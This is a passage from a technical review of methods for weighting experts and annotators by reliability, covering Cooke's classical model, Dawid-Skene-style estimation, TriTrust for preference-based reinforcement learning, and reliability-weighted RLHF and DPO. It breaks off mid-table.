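Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, derived the best rule for people who share a goal but differ in their ability to find the right course of action. The rule gives zero weight to someone who guesses and negative weight to someone who is usually wrong, because a no from that person is evidence for yes.

For a Boltzmann-rational expert, this weight equals β times the gap in value between the two options. PGPlanner instead gives every expert the same weight.

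Take three experts with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. Their weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The two weaker experts have only 0.81 between them, so the first expert always decides and the group is right 90% of the time. With a simple majority, the group does worse than the first expert would alone:

0.9 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.4) + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.792

Six colleagues, each with an accuracy of 0.6, would outvote the first expert if they all disagreed with that expert, because their combined weight is 2.43. This would happen in less than 1% of cases, and the six would be right in 56% of those, so consulting them raises the group's accuracy only from 0.900 to 0.901.

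*Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* specifies when a simple majority vote, which counts all experts equally, is the best rule. In a group of three, it is best when no expert outweighs the other two combined. If two of the experts are each right 60% of the time, a simple majority is therefore best when the third expert's accuracy is between 50% and about 69%.

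### When the conditions fail

The rule assumes that experts make independent errors. Suppose the six colleagues trained together and always give the same answer. They should share a single weight of 0.41, but the rule counts that weight six times. They therefore outvote the better expert in every disagreement, and the group's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. Nitzan and Paroush later identified the best rule for completely dependent votes in *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*.

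Unequal prior odds are easier to handle. If 95% of such plans work, the yes side starts with a weight of ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. A no from the best of the three experts is then no longer enough to reject a plan, but a no from all three is barely enough, because their combined weight is 3.01.

The threshold also shifts when one kind of error is worse than the other. If approving a bad plan is ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, and the prior odds are equal, the total weight for yes must exceed the total weight for no by at least ln 10, or 2.30. The three experts can reach that margin only if all of them vote yes. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* covers the general case and shows when the best rule requires more than a simple majority.

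The condition that p is known causes the most trouble in practice. An expert who answers all ten test questions correctly has an estimated p of 1 and an infinite weight. *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (2026) avoids this by basing weights on people's assessed performance and limiting each person's influence.

Smaller errors in p can also make the group less accurate. Suppose three experts are each right 70% of the time, but by luck they score nine, six and six out of ten on a test. These scores give the same weights as in the earlier example, so the first expert decides alone and the group is right 70% of the time. A simple majority would be right 78% of the time. Compared with a simple majority, weighting by score gains about 11 percentage points if the scores reflect real differences and loses about 8 if they are luck.

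*Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) compares following the best expert with taking a simple majority when the panel members' exact abilities are unknown. Under its assumptions about how ability is distributed, following the best expert is much more likely to be optimal, especially on large panels, though this still requires identifying the best expert.

### Cooke's classical model

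Experts often have to estimate a quantity, such as how far an ice sheet will raise the sea level. The mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model weights each expert's estimate by that expert's performance on a test. Analysts have used it to assess nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

The test questions come from the experts' own field, and the analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes a question that 48 experts on food-borne illness answered. Inspectors tested 11,277 samples of raw ground beef for Salmonella in 2016, and the experts had to say how many were positive. The answer was 200. Each expert gives three values, which they think the true number has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

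These three values divide the possible answers into four bins. For a well-calibrated expert, the bins should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values over many questions. If q is the expected share for a bin, s the actual share and N the number of questions, the mismatch is:

T = 2N × Σ s × ln(s / q)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least as large as the observed one by chance. Analysts read it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near zero means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the expert's mismatch.

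An expert could be well calibrated by giving ranges so wide that they are useless, so the model also has an information score. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's answers and the true value, and extends it by 10% on each side. If r is the share of this interval that a bin covers, then:

information = average over questions of Σ q × ln(q / r)

An expert whose 90% range covers the middle 60% of the interval, with the median in the centre, scores 0.23. Narrowing the range to 40% of the interval raises the score to 0.55, and narrowing it to 20% raises the score to 1.15.

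An expert's weight is proportional to calibration × information, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. Here is a made-up panel with ten test questions and a cut-off of 0.05:

| Expert | True values in each bin | Calibration | Information | Weight without cut-off | Weight with cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 76% | 77% |
| Confident | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 23% | 23% |
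| Very confident | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 1% | 0% |

The very confident expert gave much narrower ranges than the cautious one, but six of the ten true values fell outside the confident expert's ranges. The information scores differ by a factor of five and the calibration scores by a factor of more than 400, so calibration largely determines the weights.

In practice, the analyst chooses the cut-off by trial (Calleo, 2026, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*). Each possible cut-off produces a combined forecast, which the analyst scores on the test questions as if it came from another expert. The analyst then uses the cut-off whose forecast scores highest, which often leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

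The model averages the experts' probability distributions rather than their stated values. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the distributions gives substantial probability to both experts' ranges.

### Performance weights against equal weights

Cooke and colleagues compared performance weights with equal weights on 49 panels run since 2006, with a total of 530 experts and 580 test questions. They set the weights using about 80% of each panel's questions, scored the combined forecasts on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights did better on 42 of the 49 panels. Their combined score, calibration times information, was on average 1.63 times that of equal weights. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of performance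 weights doing better on 42 or more panels would be about 2 in 10 million.

The gain came from narrower ranges. On calibration alone, performance weights did slightly worse, averaging 0.43 against 0.54, where a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) had found the same pattern on the first 33 of these panels. Performance weights did better on 26 of them and had about double the information score, which means ranges roughly half as wide. Performance weights are therefore most useful to someone who needs a precise forecast and can accept slightly worse calibration.

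For single best guesses, most of the benefit comes from asking experts about their uncertainty at all. The usual method, averaging the experts' medians, typically produced errors 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted forecast's median and 1.46 times as large as those of the equally weighted forecast's median. Performance weighting therefore accounts for a factor of only about 1.13, even on the questions used to set the weights. In the Salmonella example, the average of the medians was 533, while both combined forecasts had medians close to 200. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, reports that experts' errors are so prone to extreme values that the average of their guesses may not settle down as more are added.

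### How far to trust the comparison

Early evidence for the model was weaker. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that the first large comparison, on 45 panels, scored the forecasts on the same questions used to set the weights. The comparison also measured performance by calibration times information, which is the quantity that the weights reward.

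Robert Clemen was the first to test performance weights on questions left out of their calculation. They did better on 9 of 14 panels, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in a study of 28 panels, but not in a later one of 40. All three studies removed one question at a time, and Colson and Cooke argue that this is unfair to performance weights. Removing a question that an expert did badly on raises that expert's weight, and the higher weight is then used to forecast the answer to that question.

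Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, partly answer the complaint about the calibration measure. They scored the 49 panels with five measures of calibration, four of which favoured performance weights. Weights based on the standard measure still scored higher than equal weights on a different one, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, by 0.52 to 0.39. The fifth measure doesn't penalise experts who consistently guess too high or too low. However, these tests reused the questions from which the weights were calculated.

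The small number of test questions is a more serious problem. Most panels answer about ten, too few for the chi-square approximation behind the calibration score to work well. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one set, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%. The researchers acknowledge that such tests support the method in general but cannot validate a panel's particular weights.

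Even those few questions may overlap. Calleo describes a study of political violence in which 8 of the 21 test questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in different regions in the same year. An unexpected worldwide surge would make a good expert wrong on all eight. Calleo estimates that the 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 independent ones, though the estimate depends on the model of overlap used. In simulations with strong overlap, up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts received a standard score below 0.05, when only 5% should. Correcting for the overlap made the scores fairer to individual experts but did not improve the combined forecasts, and sometimes made them slightly worse.

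A good test score may also reflect luck rather than skill. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If experts differed only by luck, about 2 of the 49 real panels should have had a higher average calibration score than 95% of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. The researchers estimate that on about a fifth of panels, the experts have no lasting differences in skill.

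This isn't quite the evidence against equal weights that they take it to be, because real differences between experts help only if the analyst can measure them well enough. The shuffling test also shows only that skill carries over from one test question to another. Analysts usually can't check whether it carries over to the question that matters because, as Colson and Cooke point out, the answer to that question is rarely observed.

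Which experts appear skilled also depends on what the test measures. In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) picked the expert on each panel whose best guesses were closest to the truth in percentage terms. Half of these experts had calibration scores of about 0.02 or less. An expert may guess the number of contaminated samples well but misjudge how uncertain that guess is.

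Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, found that agreement among experts does not predict how well a panel performs. Agreement is therefore not a good reason to skip test questions, even though finding good ones takes time and knowledge of the field. The result is also a reason for caution about methods that estimate reliability without known answers.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

A similar problem arises in combining economic forecasts, where it is called the forecast combination puzzle. According to *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023), combinations with carefully optimised weights generally do no better than simple averages. *The Simulacrum* (2026) gives the common explanation that errors in estimating the weights cancel out the gain from using them, as with the three experts who got nine, six and six out of ten. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* instead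 attributes the puzzle to the underlying forecasts, which are so variable that they can hide whatever difference the weights make.

Evidence on whether estimated weights beat equal weights differs between fields. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) found no clear or consistent benefit from estimated weights in real economic data, although they did better in its simulations, even with little data. In *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025), equal weights did worse than most other methods at predicting when the first hard freeze would come. All the methods performed poorly when training data were scarce and the sources uneven.

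Cooke's panels may be an exception because their members differ so much in calibration. On the 33 panels Colson and Cooke studied, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. About three quarters of the experts in the larger set scored below 0.05. Ten questions are enough to detect differences that large, but not to rank several good experts.

This suggests using the scores to give the worst experts less weight without relying too heavily on the best one. Calleo's simulations, which used eight experts, 20 test questions and 40 new questions, support this. Without a cut-off, performance weights had 16% to 19% less forecast error than equal weights. The optimised cut-off gave nearly all the weight to one or two experts, and the error then ranged from 6% less than with equal weights to 1% more.

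The real panels seem to show the opposite. Their advantage over equal weights was larger when all the weight went to the best expert (a ratio of 2.0, against 1.4 otherwise). This may be partly because the combined score strongly rewards the narrow ranges that a single expert gives, whereas Calleo measured how far forecasts were from the truth. The real panels that relied on one expert may also have had an unusually good one.

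### Updating the weights after each decision

A system that makes many decisions doesn't need a separate test of its experts if it learns the right answer after each decision. Liu and Etesami (2025), in *Online Mixture of Experts*, present two algorithms that learn which experts to trust from this feedback. They measure regret, the accuracy lost compared with a system given every expert's competence from the start. They prove that, under ideal conditions, total regret grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero.

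The first algorithm looks for the best committee in which every member has one vote. Liu and Etesami prove that this committee always consists of the most competent experts, so the algorithm only has to find how many to include. With accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the best committee is the first expert alone. With three experts at 0.8, it is all three, and their majority is right 89.6% of the time. Older methods such as EXP4 guarantee only that the system will eventually match the best single expert, who in this case is right 80% of the time.

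The second algorithm gives experts unequal votes and adjusts them as results come in. For questions with two possible answers, the best weights are again the log-odds. The proof doesn't carry over to questions with more than two, so the algorithm has to search for good weights. Liu and Etesami tested their methods with language models as the experts. Both methods need someone to score the answers after every round, which is easy for a quiz but hard for a plan whose results take years to appear.

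Learned weights can also be slow to change when an expert improves. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part i* (2025) combined weather forecasts, some of which were deliberately or systematically biased. For a few days in mid-December, some of the biased forecasts became good for the Alpine town of Chamonix, but their weights stayed near zero. The algorithms set weights by each forecast's total past error, so a few good days could not make up for a long bad record. They were also designed to match the best fixed mixture of forecasts, and a fixed mixture cannot give an expert more weight only under the conditions where that expert is worth following.

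## Learning whom to trust when no answers are known

Cooke's test questions and the algorithms of Liu and Etesami both depend on someone learning the right answers. Without those answers, a system can still compare the experts with one another. An expert who usually agrees with the rest is probably reliable, provided the rest are reliable too.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated how often each observer makes mistakes in patients' records, even when the true answer is unavailable. Their method uses the current estimates of the observers' error rates to calculate how probable each possible answer is, then treats those probabilities as the truth and recalculates the error rates. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing noticeably.

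In a made-up example, five people answer yes-or-no questions, and the method starts from a simple majority vote. Two people agree with the majority 90% of the time and the other three 70%. The log-odds rule gives the pair a combined weight of 4.39 and the other three 2.54, so the pair's answer replaces the majority's wherever the three had outvoted the pair. The pair's estimated accuracy then rises further, because it is measured against the new answers.

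In *Learning From Crowds*, Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) extended the method to radiologists' readings of scans. Only a biopsy can show whether a lesion is cancerous, and biopsies are expensive and potentially dangerous. Their program therefore estimates each radiologist's reliability from the readings alone, while training a classifier to recognise cancer.

### Experts who are reliably wrong

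The log-odds rule gives a negative weight to someone who is usually wrong, so that their answers count in reverse. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, built this into a program called GLAD, which gives each labeller an ability score that can be negative:

P(label is correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ability × easiness of the image))

A labeller with zero ability is guessing, while one with a strongly negative ability can tell the categories apart but gives the opposite label, out of malice or because they misunderstood the instructions. In one test, 20 online workers judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs were genuine. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts on 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for a majority vote. When the researchers added simulated labellers who tended to answer wrongly, GLAD reversed their labels, while the majority vote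 became steadily less accurate.

*Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) applies a similar method to comparisons. Its program, Crowd-BT, estimates the probability that each annotator reports the true preference. If that probability is 0.5, the annotator's answers have no effect on the ranking. If it is near 0, the program treats each answer as evidence for the opposite preference. The researchers used Crowd-BT to rank 491 documents by reading difficulty, from 12,728 comparisons by 624 people. It put 70% of document pairs in the right order, compared with 68% for a model that treats all annotators alike. The gain was small, probably because most of these annotators were good.

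### Learning trust and reward together

These programs label or rank a fixed collection of items. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, apply the idea to preference-based reinforcement learning, where the reward function must also score behaviour that nobody has compared yet. Their method, TriTrust, learns one reward function for everybody and one trust value, α, for each expert. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of two clips, then:

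P(expert prefers clip 1) = σ(α(R₁ − R₂)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

This is the Boltzmann formula with α in place of β, but α can be negative, so the formula can also describe someone who reliably picks the worse option. With a gap of 2, an expert with α = −1 picks the better clip 12% of the time.

The system learns α by gradient descent, which means making many small changes that each improve the fit to the answers. Let y be 1 if the expert picks clip 1 and 0 if they pick clip 2. Each answer then changes α in proportion to:

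(y − σ(α(R₁ − R₂))) × (R₁ − R₂)

The first bracket is the error in the system's prediction. In the made-up example below, clip 1 is worth 2 more than clip 2. The table gives the average push on α for three kinds of expert.

| Expert | Picks clip 1 | Push when α = 0.5 | Push when α = 0 | Push stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 88% | +0.30 | +0.76 | α = 1 |
| Random | 50% | −0.46 | 0 | α = 0 |
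| Consistently wrong | 12% | −1.22 | −0.76 | α = −1 |

The reliable expert picks clip 1 more often than the system predicts, so the system's trust in that expert, α, rises. For the random expert, updates always push α back towards zero. The consistently wrong expert picks clip 1 so rarely that α falls below zero. From then on, that expert's vote for clip 2 counts as evidence for clip 1. At α = −1, it changes the reward as much as a vote for clip 1 from an expert with α = 1.

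This calculation holds the reward fixed, whereas TriTrust updates the reward and the trust values together, from small random batches of answers. Hosseini and colleagues therefore do not claim that trust must converge to the right values. They add safeguards, such as rescaling trust so that the value largest in magnitude is always 1 or −1, and further reducing the weight of experts whose trust is near zero.

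### The sign problem

The formula contains only the product of trust and the gap in reward. Changing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves that product the same (1 × 2 equals −1 × −2), so both versions fit the data equally well. More answers from the same experts can't settle which version is right, and a robot trained on the reversed reward would pursue what people don't want.

TriTrust in effect decides whom to trust by a vote among the experts. It starts with a reward of zero for everything and the same trust in everyone, so the first update counts all experts equally. If reliable experts outnumber consistently wrong ones, the reward starts to move in the right direction. Trust in the reliable experts then grows, which pushes the reward further that way. If the consistently wrong experts outnumber the reliable ones, the same process leads to the reversed reward, and the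 system ends up distrusting the reliable experts.

Hosseini and colleagues tested this on simulated comparisons with a known reward and no robot. They tried all 66 mixtures of ten experts who were each reliable, random or consistently wrong, with 100 runs per mixture. When reliable experts outnumbered consistently wrong ones, the method found the right direction in about 99% of runs. When the two groups were equal, it did little better than chance, and when the wrong experts outnumbered the reliable ones, it chose the reversed reward. Random experts had little influence, though a large number of them could make the result less clear when the other two groups were close in size.

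The initial reward also affects the result. When it was large and random, the success rate with a reliable majority fell to about 57%, because the reward already favored one direction before any expert had voted. In tests with four experts and a reliable majority, starting values of about a neural network's normal size still gave the right direction at least 92% of the time.

The method also worked when an expert was wrong in milder ways. When the researchers weakened one consistently wrong expert among three reliable ones, trust in that expert stayed negative but moved closer to zero. Trust in an expert who reversed their answers half the time settled near zero.

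Crowd-BT has the same sign problem. Chen and colleagues simulated annotators who were right only a third of the time on average. When the program started every annotator with a perfect score, it put only 11% of pairs in the right order, almost exactly reversing the true ranking. When they instead set each annotator's starting score from five pairs with known answers, the figure rose to 90%. A few known answers can therefore take the place of a majority of reliable annotators. Hosseini and colleagues leave outside checks of this kind to future work.

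GLAD instead assumes that labellers' abilities follow a bell curve centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 1, which implies that about 84% of them are better than chance. This is reasonable for most paid annotation, but it is another form of the assumption that most labellers are reliable.

A system that can observe some of the true reward doesn't need a majority. In *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021) trained a program to play a small version of Pac-Man while simulated trainers marked some of its moves as right or wrong. The program estimated each trainer's consistency by alternating steps like those of Dawid and Skene, but it also used its own experience of which moves earned points. With eight trainers who were right between 20% and 90% of the time, the estimates all converged on the true values.

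The researchers also gave the program one trainer at a time. A trainer who was right 20% of the time helped about as much as one who was right 80% of the time. When the program instead assumed that every trainer was right 80% of the time, it played far worse if that assumption was wrong. The program could estimate a trainer's reliability because the game had a score, which a system that learns its whole reward function from people would not have.

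### The learner underneath and its simulated teachers

TriTrust changes only how a system learns the reward. For everything else it uses PEBBLE (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a method designed to need fewer answers from people. An untrained robot mostly flails, and a person can learn little from comparing two clips of flailing. PEBBLE therefore first has the robot explore, giving it an artificial reward for reaching situations unlike those it has already seen. The robot then learns from a teacher's comparisons in the usual way. Whenever the reward function changes, PEBBLE recalculates the rewards for all the robot's past experience, so the robot can keep learning from old attempts.

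A robot trained with PEBBLE on 1,400 answers did as well on simulated walking and running tasks as one trained directly on the true reward. The teacher in these tests was a script that never made a mistake. The researchers also acted as teachers themselves, as Das and colleagues did with PGPlanner. They used 50 answers to teach a one-legged robot to do a backflip and 200 to teach another robot to walk on both legs. A hand-written reward had led that second robot to use only one leg.

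PEBBLE has no way to tell a good teacher from a bad one. *B-Pref*, published the same year, provided the first standard set of faulty teachers for such learners. Each simulated teacher departs from perfection in one way:

- One chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1.
- One reverses a random 10% of its answers.
- One declines to answer when neither clip shows much of the desired behaviour.
- One calls two clips equal when their rewards are close.
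- One is short-sighted and gives more weight to the end of each clip.

Lee and colleagues found that teachers who sometimes declined to answer or called ties did no harm, and were more useful than the perfect teacher on a difficult task with a four-legged robot. Random errors often led to poor results. Short-sightedness was the only systematic bias tested. Each learner had a single teacher, so the tests couldn't show whether a system would recognise one unreliable person among several.

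Later methods were designed mainly for random errors. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) discards answers that differ too much from what the learned reward predicts, and reverses the most extreme ones. Another method, MCP, mixes existing comparisons into new training examples, which dilutes the wrong answers. Neither method records who gave which answer.

### Tests on simulated robots

Hosseini and colleagues compared TriTrust with PEBBLE, RIME and MCP on three tasks, with ten runs of each. Four simulated experts supplied the comparisons, three of them reliable and one consistently wrong. Each expert judged different pairs of clips, so the system could not settle any question by majority vote. It could compare the experts only through the reward function, because learning from one expert's answers also changed its predictions of the others' answers.

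Sweep-Into, in which a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, was the hardest of the three tasks for the older methods. TriTrust succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a robot trained on the true reward. RIME succeeded roughly half as often as TriTrust, and PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero. On Cheetah-Run, where a simulated animal must run fast, TriTrust reached a return (total reward) of about 800, while RIME, the best of the others, reached at most 570. TriTrust also kept a high success rate at opening a door, while PEBBLE's fell sharply.

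The gaps were smaller when the fourth expert answered at random. In that case all the methods learned to sweep, and TriTrust started more slowly than RIME before overtaking it. On Cheetah-Run, TriTrust took the lead only in the second half of training. Its advantage is therefore largest with the kind of expert it was designed for. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that RIME and MCP were not built to handle an expert who is always wrong.

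A fairer comparison is with a method that also takes into account which expert gave each answer. The researchers tested one on a fourth task, Walker-Walk, with two reliable experts, two who answered at random and one who was consistently wrong. This method used the same reward network as TriTrust but, following Dawid and Skene, gave each expert a probability of reporting the true preference. Its return levelled off at about 850 and fell to roughly 700 late in training, while TriTrust's held at about 950. TriTrust's safeguards accounted for much of its performance. Without the extra reduction in weight for low-trust experts, its return stalled at about 550.

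Results on Walker-Walk also gave some evidence that a consistently wrong expert is more useful than a random one. With two reliable experts and three random ones, TriTrust's return after 500 comparisons was 263. Making one of the random experts consistently wrong raised it to 533. This gain was unusually large. The average across four such pairs of mixtures was 98, one pair showed no gain, and the difference had closed by 3,000 comparisons. Each figure comes from only five runs.

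### When experts share a mistake

All the experts in these tests were simulated, and each followed the true reward, reversed it or guessed. None of them shared a partial misunderstanding, such as annotators have when they all favour the longer of two answers. Dawid and Skene's method, in its usual form, assumes that people's errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. Raykar and colleagues make the same assumption and admit that it is not true in general.

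In an example made up for this report, four experts answer ten yes-or-no questions. Three trained together and always give the same answers, which are wrong on four questions. The fourth is always right. The three always decide the majority vote, so it is right on only six questions. If we score each expert by agreement with the majority, the three appear perfect and the fourth appears 60% accurate.

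The alternating steps don't correct this. Since the three experts appear perfect, the next step gives them even more weight, and the answers stay the same. A different starting point could lead to the correct account, in which the fourth expert is perfect and the other three are 60% accurate. But the wrong account makes the experts' answers about 700,000 times more likely, because it requires only one expert to have made four mistakes, whereas under the correct account the three experts' identical mistakes have to be coincidences. Asking more questions of the same kind would favor the wrong account even more.

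TriTrust would probably fail in a similar way. If three experts all preferred robots that move impressively to robots that finish the job, the reward function would learn to score impressive movement highly. TriTrust would then lower the trust it assigns to a fourth expert who cared only about the job. The condition that reliable experts outnumber consistently wrong ones would not prevent this, because the three would be right about most clips.

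Known answers can expose a shared mistake if they cover the disputed questions. Suppose someone finds the answers to five of the ten questions, including two on which the experts disagree. The three experts score three out of five and the fourth scores five. To avoid an infinite weight, the system can add one right and one wrong answer to each record. The log-odds weights are then 0.29 for each of the three and 1.79 for the fourth, so the fourth now wins every dispute. But people are most likely to know the answers to easy questions. If all five known answers were to questions from the six on which everyone agrees, all four experts would get full marks.

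## Weighting the judgements that train language models

Language models mostly handle open-ended requests that have no reference answers, so developers often train them by preference-based reinforcement learning, in which many annotators compare pairs of answers. An alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward function and uses the same comparisons to raise the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Both approaches usually rely on the Boltzmann formula with one reward function and one β. As Liu and colleagues point out, this assumes that all annotators choose in the same way, so a specialist's careful judgement counts as much as a guess from someone who skimmed both answers.

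Real annotators often disagree. Freedman and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 23% to 37%, from papers published between 2020 and 2022. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) measured disagreement differently, using two public datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. When every annotator had an equal vote, 12% of comparisons in each dataset were ties. After the researchers accounted for reliability, a tie was the most probable verdict for 29% of comparisons in one dataset and 32% in the other.

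### Why a single β cannot describe a crowd

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a mixture of Boltzmann-rational people can choose at rates that no single Boltzmann-rational person would. In a made-up example, all annotators share the same values: answer A is worth 2 more than B, and B is worth 2 more than C. Half of them have β = 1 and the other half choose at random. The group picks A over B 69% of the time, and B over C 69% of the time. A single Boltzmann-rational person with those two rates would pick A over C 83% of the time, but the group does so only 74% of the time.

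Developers fit the formula anyway, and with enough data the fitted reward ranks answers by how often they beat an alternative drawn at random from the dataset. The ranking can therefore depend on which alternatives the developers happened to include. Shirali and colleagues tested this on 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions and found that changing how often each option appeared as an alternative could change the ranking for 20% of them.

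*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that the fitted ranking can be wrong even when the majority prefers the better answer in every pair. Suppose A is the best of three answers, but its advantage is a factual point that few annotators check. A beats B in 52% of comparisons and C in 55%, while B is visibly better than C and beats it in 80%. If each pair appears equally often, B wins 64% of its comparisons and A only 53.5%, so B gets the highest reward.

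Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. Both produce votes near 50%, and under the formula, both count as small gaps in value. More labels of the same kind can't distinguish the two cases. Low attention also makes each label less informative. Halving β roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to tell which of two similar answers is better.

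### Lowering β where a bias is likely

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own β. One of their examples is the Linda problem. People read that Linda studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination, and most then judge it more probable that she is a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that an annotator's choice reflects a bias of this sort. Then:

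β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β is one half, and k sets how sharply β falls around it. The researchers used θ = 0.4 and k = 30 on the larger of their two datasets. With these settings, β is 0.95 when D is 0.3 and 0.05 when D is 0.5, so the formula comes close to either keeping or discarding each comparison.

D depends on the annotator's answer as well as on the question. An annotator who avoids the trap in the Linda problem therefore keeps a high β, and their answer is especially informative. When the researchers scored only how likely each question was to provoke a bias, the method did no better than a fixed β.

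The smaller dataset, BRU, has 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases. The larger, CogBias, has about 30,000 test cases covering 30 biases. The researchers left out one of the 30, stereotyping, because they consider it a social bias. They reduced each question to a choice between a sound answer and a biased one. They simulated the human annotators, with three labels favouring the biased answer for every one favouring the sound answer. The table shows how often the resulting models gave the sound answer.

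| | CogBias | BRU |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the comparisons | 42.4% | about 41% |
| After training with β = 1 | 1.8% | about 10% |
| After training with an adjusted β | 67.6% | 49.2% |

On BRU, the improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant, since the test had only 21 questions. On CogBias, the adjusted β still gave 53.5% when biased labels outnumbered sound ones by five to one.

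No single β for all the votes could have worked, because changing it only rescales the gaps between the answers' scores. With three votes for the biased answer and one for the sound answer, a β of 1 puts the biased answer ahead by ln 3, or about 1.10. If the sound vote instead has a β of 0.95 and each biased vote has 0.05, the best fit puts the sound answer ahead by about 2.6.

The method's weakness is that it moves the near-optimality assumption from the annotators to the judge. On BRU, the judge was ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, which identified the more biased answer 98% of the time. On CogBias, a much smaller model did so 82% of the time, but only after the researchers had used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types it usually got wrong and reversed its scores on them. Where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, training with the adjusted β raised accuracy by over 80 percentage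 points compared with β = 1. For the four types of bias it judged correctly less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most 1 point.

Horter and colleagues also added random errors to the judge's scores. The average correct adjustment to β remained larger than the average wrong one even when the judge's accuracy fell to 57%, though they only recalculated β, without retraining the model. Random errors are also easier to handle than systematic ones. Horter and colleagues note that language models pick up cognitive biases from human data, so a judge may share the annotators' bias and give their mistakes full weight.

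The test also suited the method, because every pair contained one sound answer and one biased one, unlike most pairs in ordinary training data. The judge was right 98% of the time and the simulated annotators only 25%, so the judge could have labelled the pairs itself. The researchers compared their method with fixed and random values of β, but not with training on the judge's own choices. Human labels would matter more on questions where the annotators know something the judge doesn't.

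### One weight per annotator or one per comparison

Huang and colleagues estimate annotators' reliability from their records, jointly with the true preferences, using alternating steps like those of Dawid and Skene. They then weight each comparison by how far the reliable annotators agree. If five equally reliable annotators split three to two, the comparison gets a weight of 0.51, while a unanimous one gets 0.88. Standard training would weight them equally. The method also drops comparisons that it classes as ties.

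The researchers added this method to DPO and two related training methods, and tested it with two base models on two datasets. Scores rose in 32 of 36 comparisons. With DPO, a Llama model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, while a Qwen model's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. No gain was much above 3 points except with SimPO, an unstable training method. Most of the benefit seems to come from estimating the true preferences. Without that step, the agreement weights did little better than plain DPO on one benchmark and worse on the other two measures.

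This approach needs several labels per comparison and a record of who gave them. One of the two datasets, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers used each label's position in the list as a stand-in, which may group labels from different people. In the other dataset, some annotators had very low scores mainly because they had labelled too few items for a stable estimate.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, need only one label per comparison. Each label has a weight w between 0 and 1, and the probability that the annotator gives that label is:

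P = 1/2 + (w − 1/2)m

Here m measures how strongly the model being trained agrees with the label, from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). For example, m is 0.76 if the model puts the chosen answer ahead by 2, and −0.76 if it puts that answer behind by 2.

| Weight | P if m = 0.76 | P if m = −0.76 | Effect of the label on training |
|---|---|---|---|
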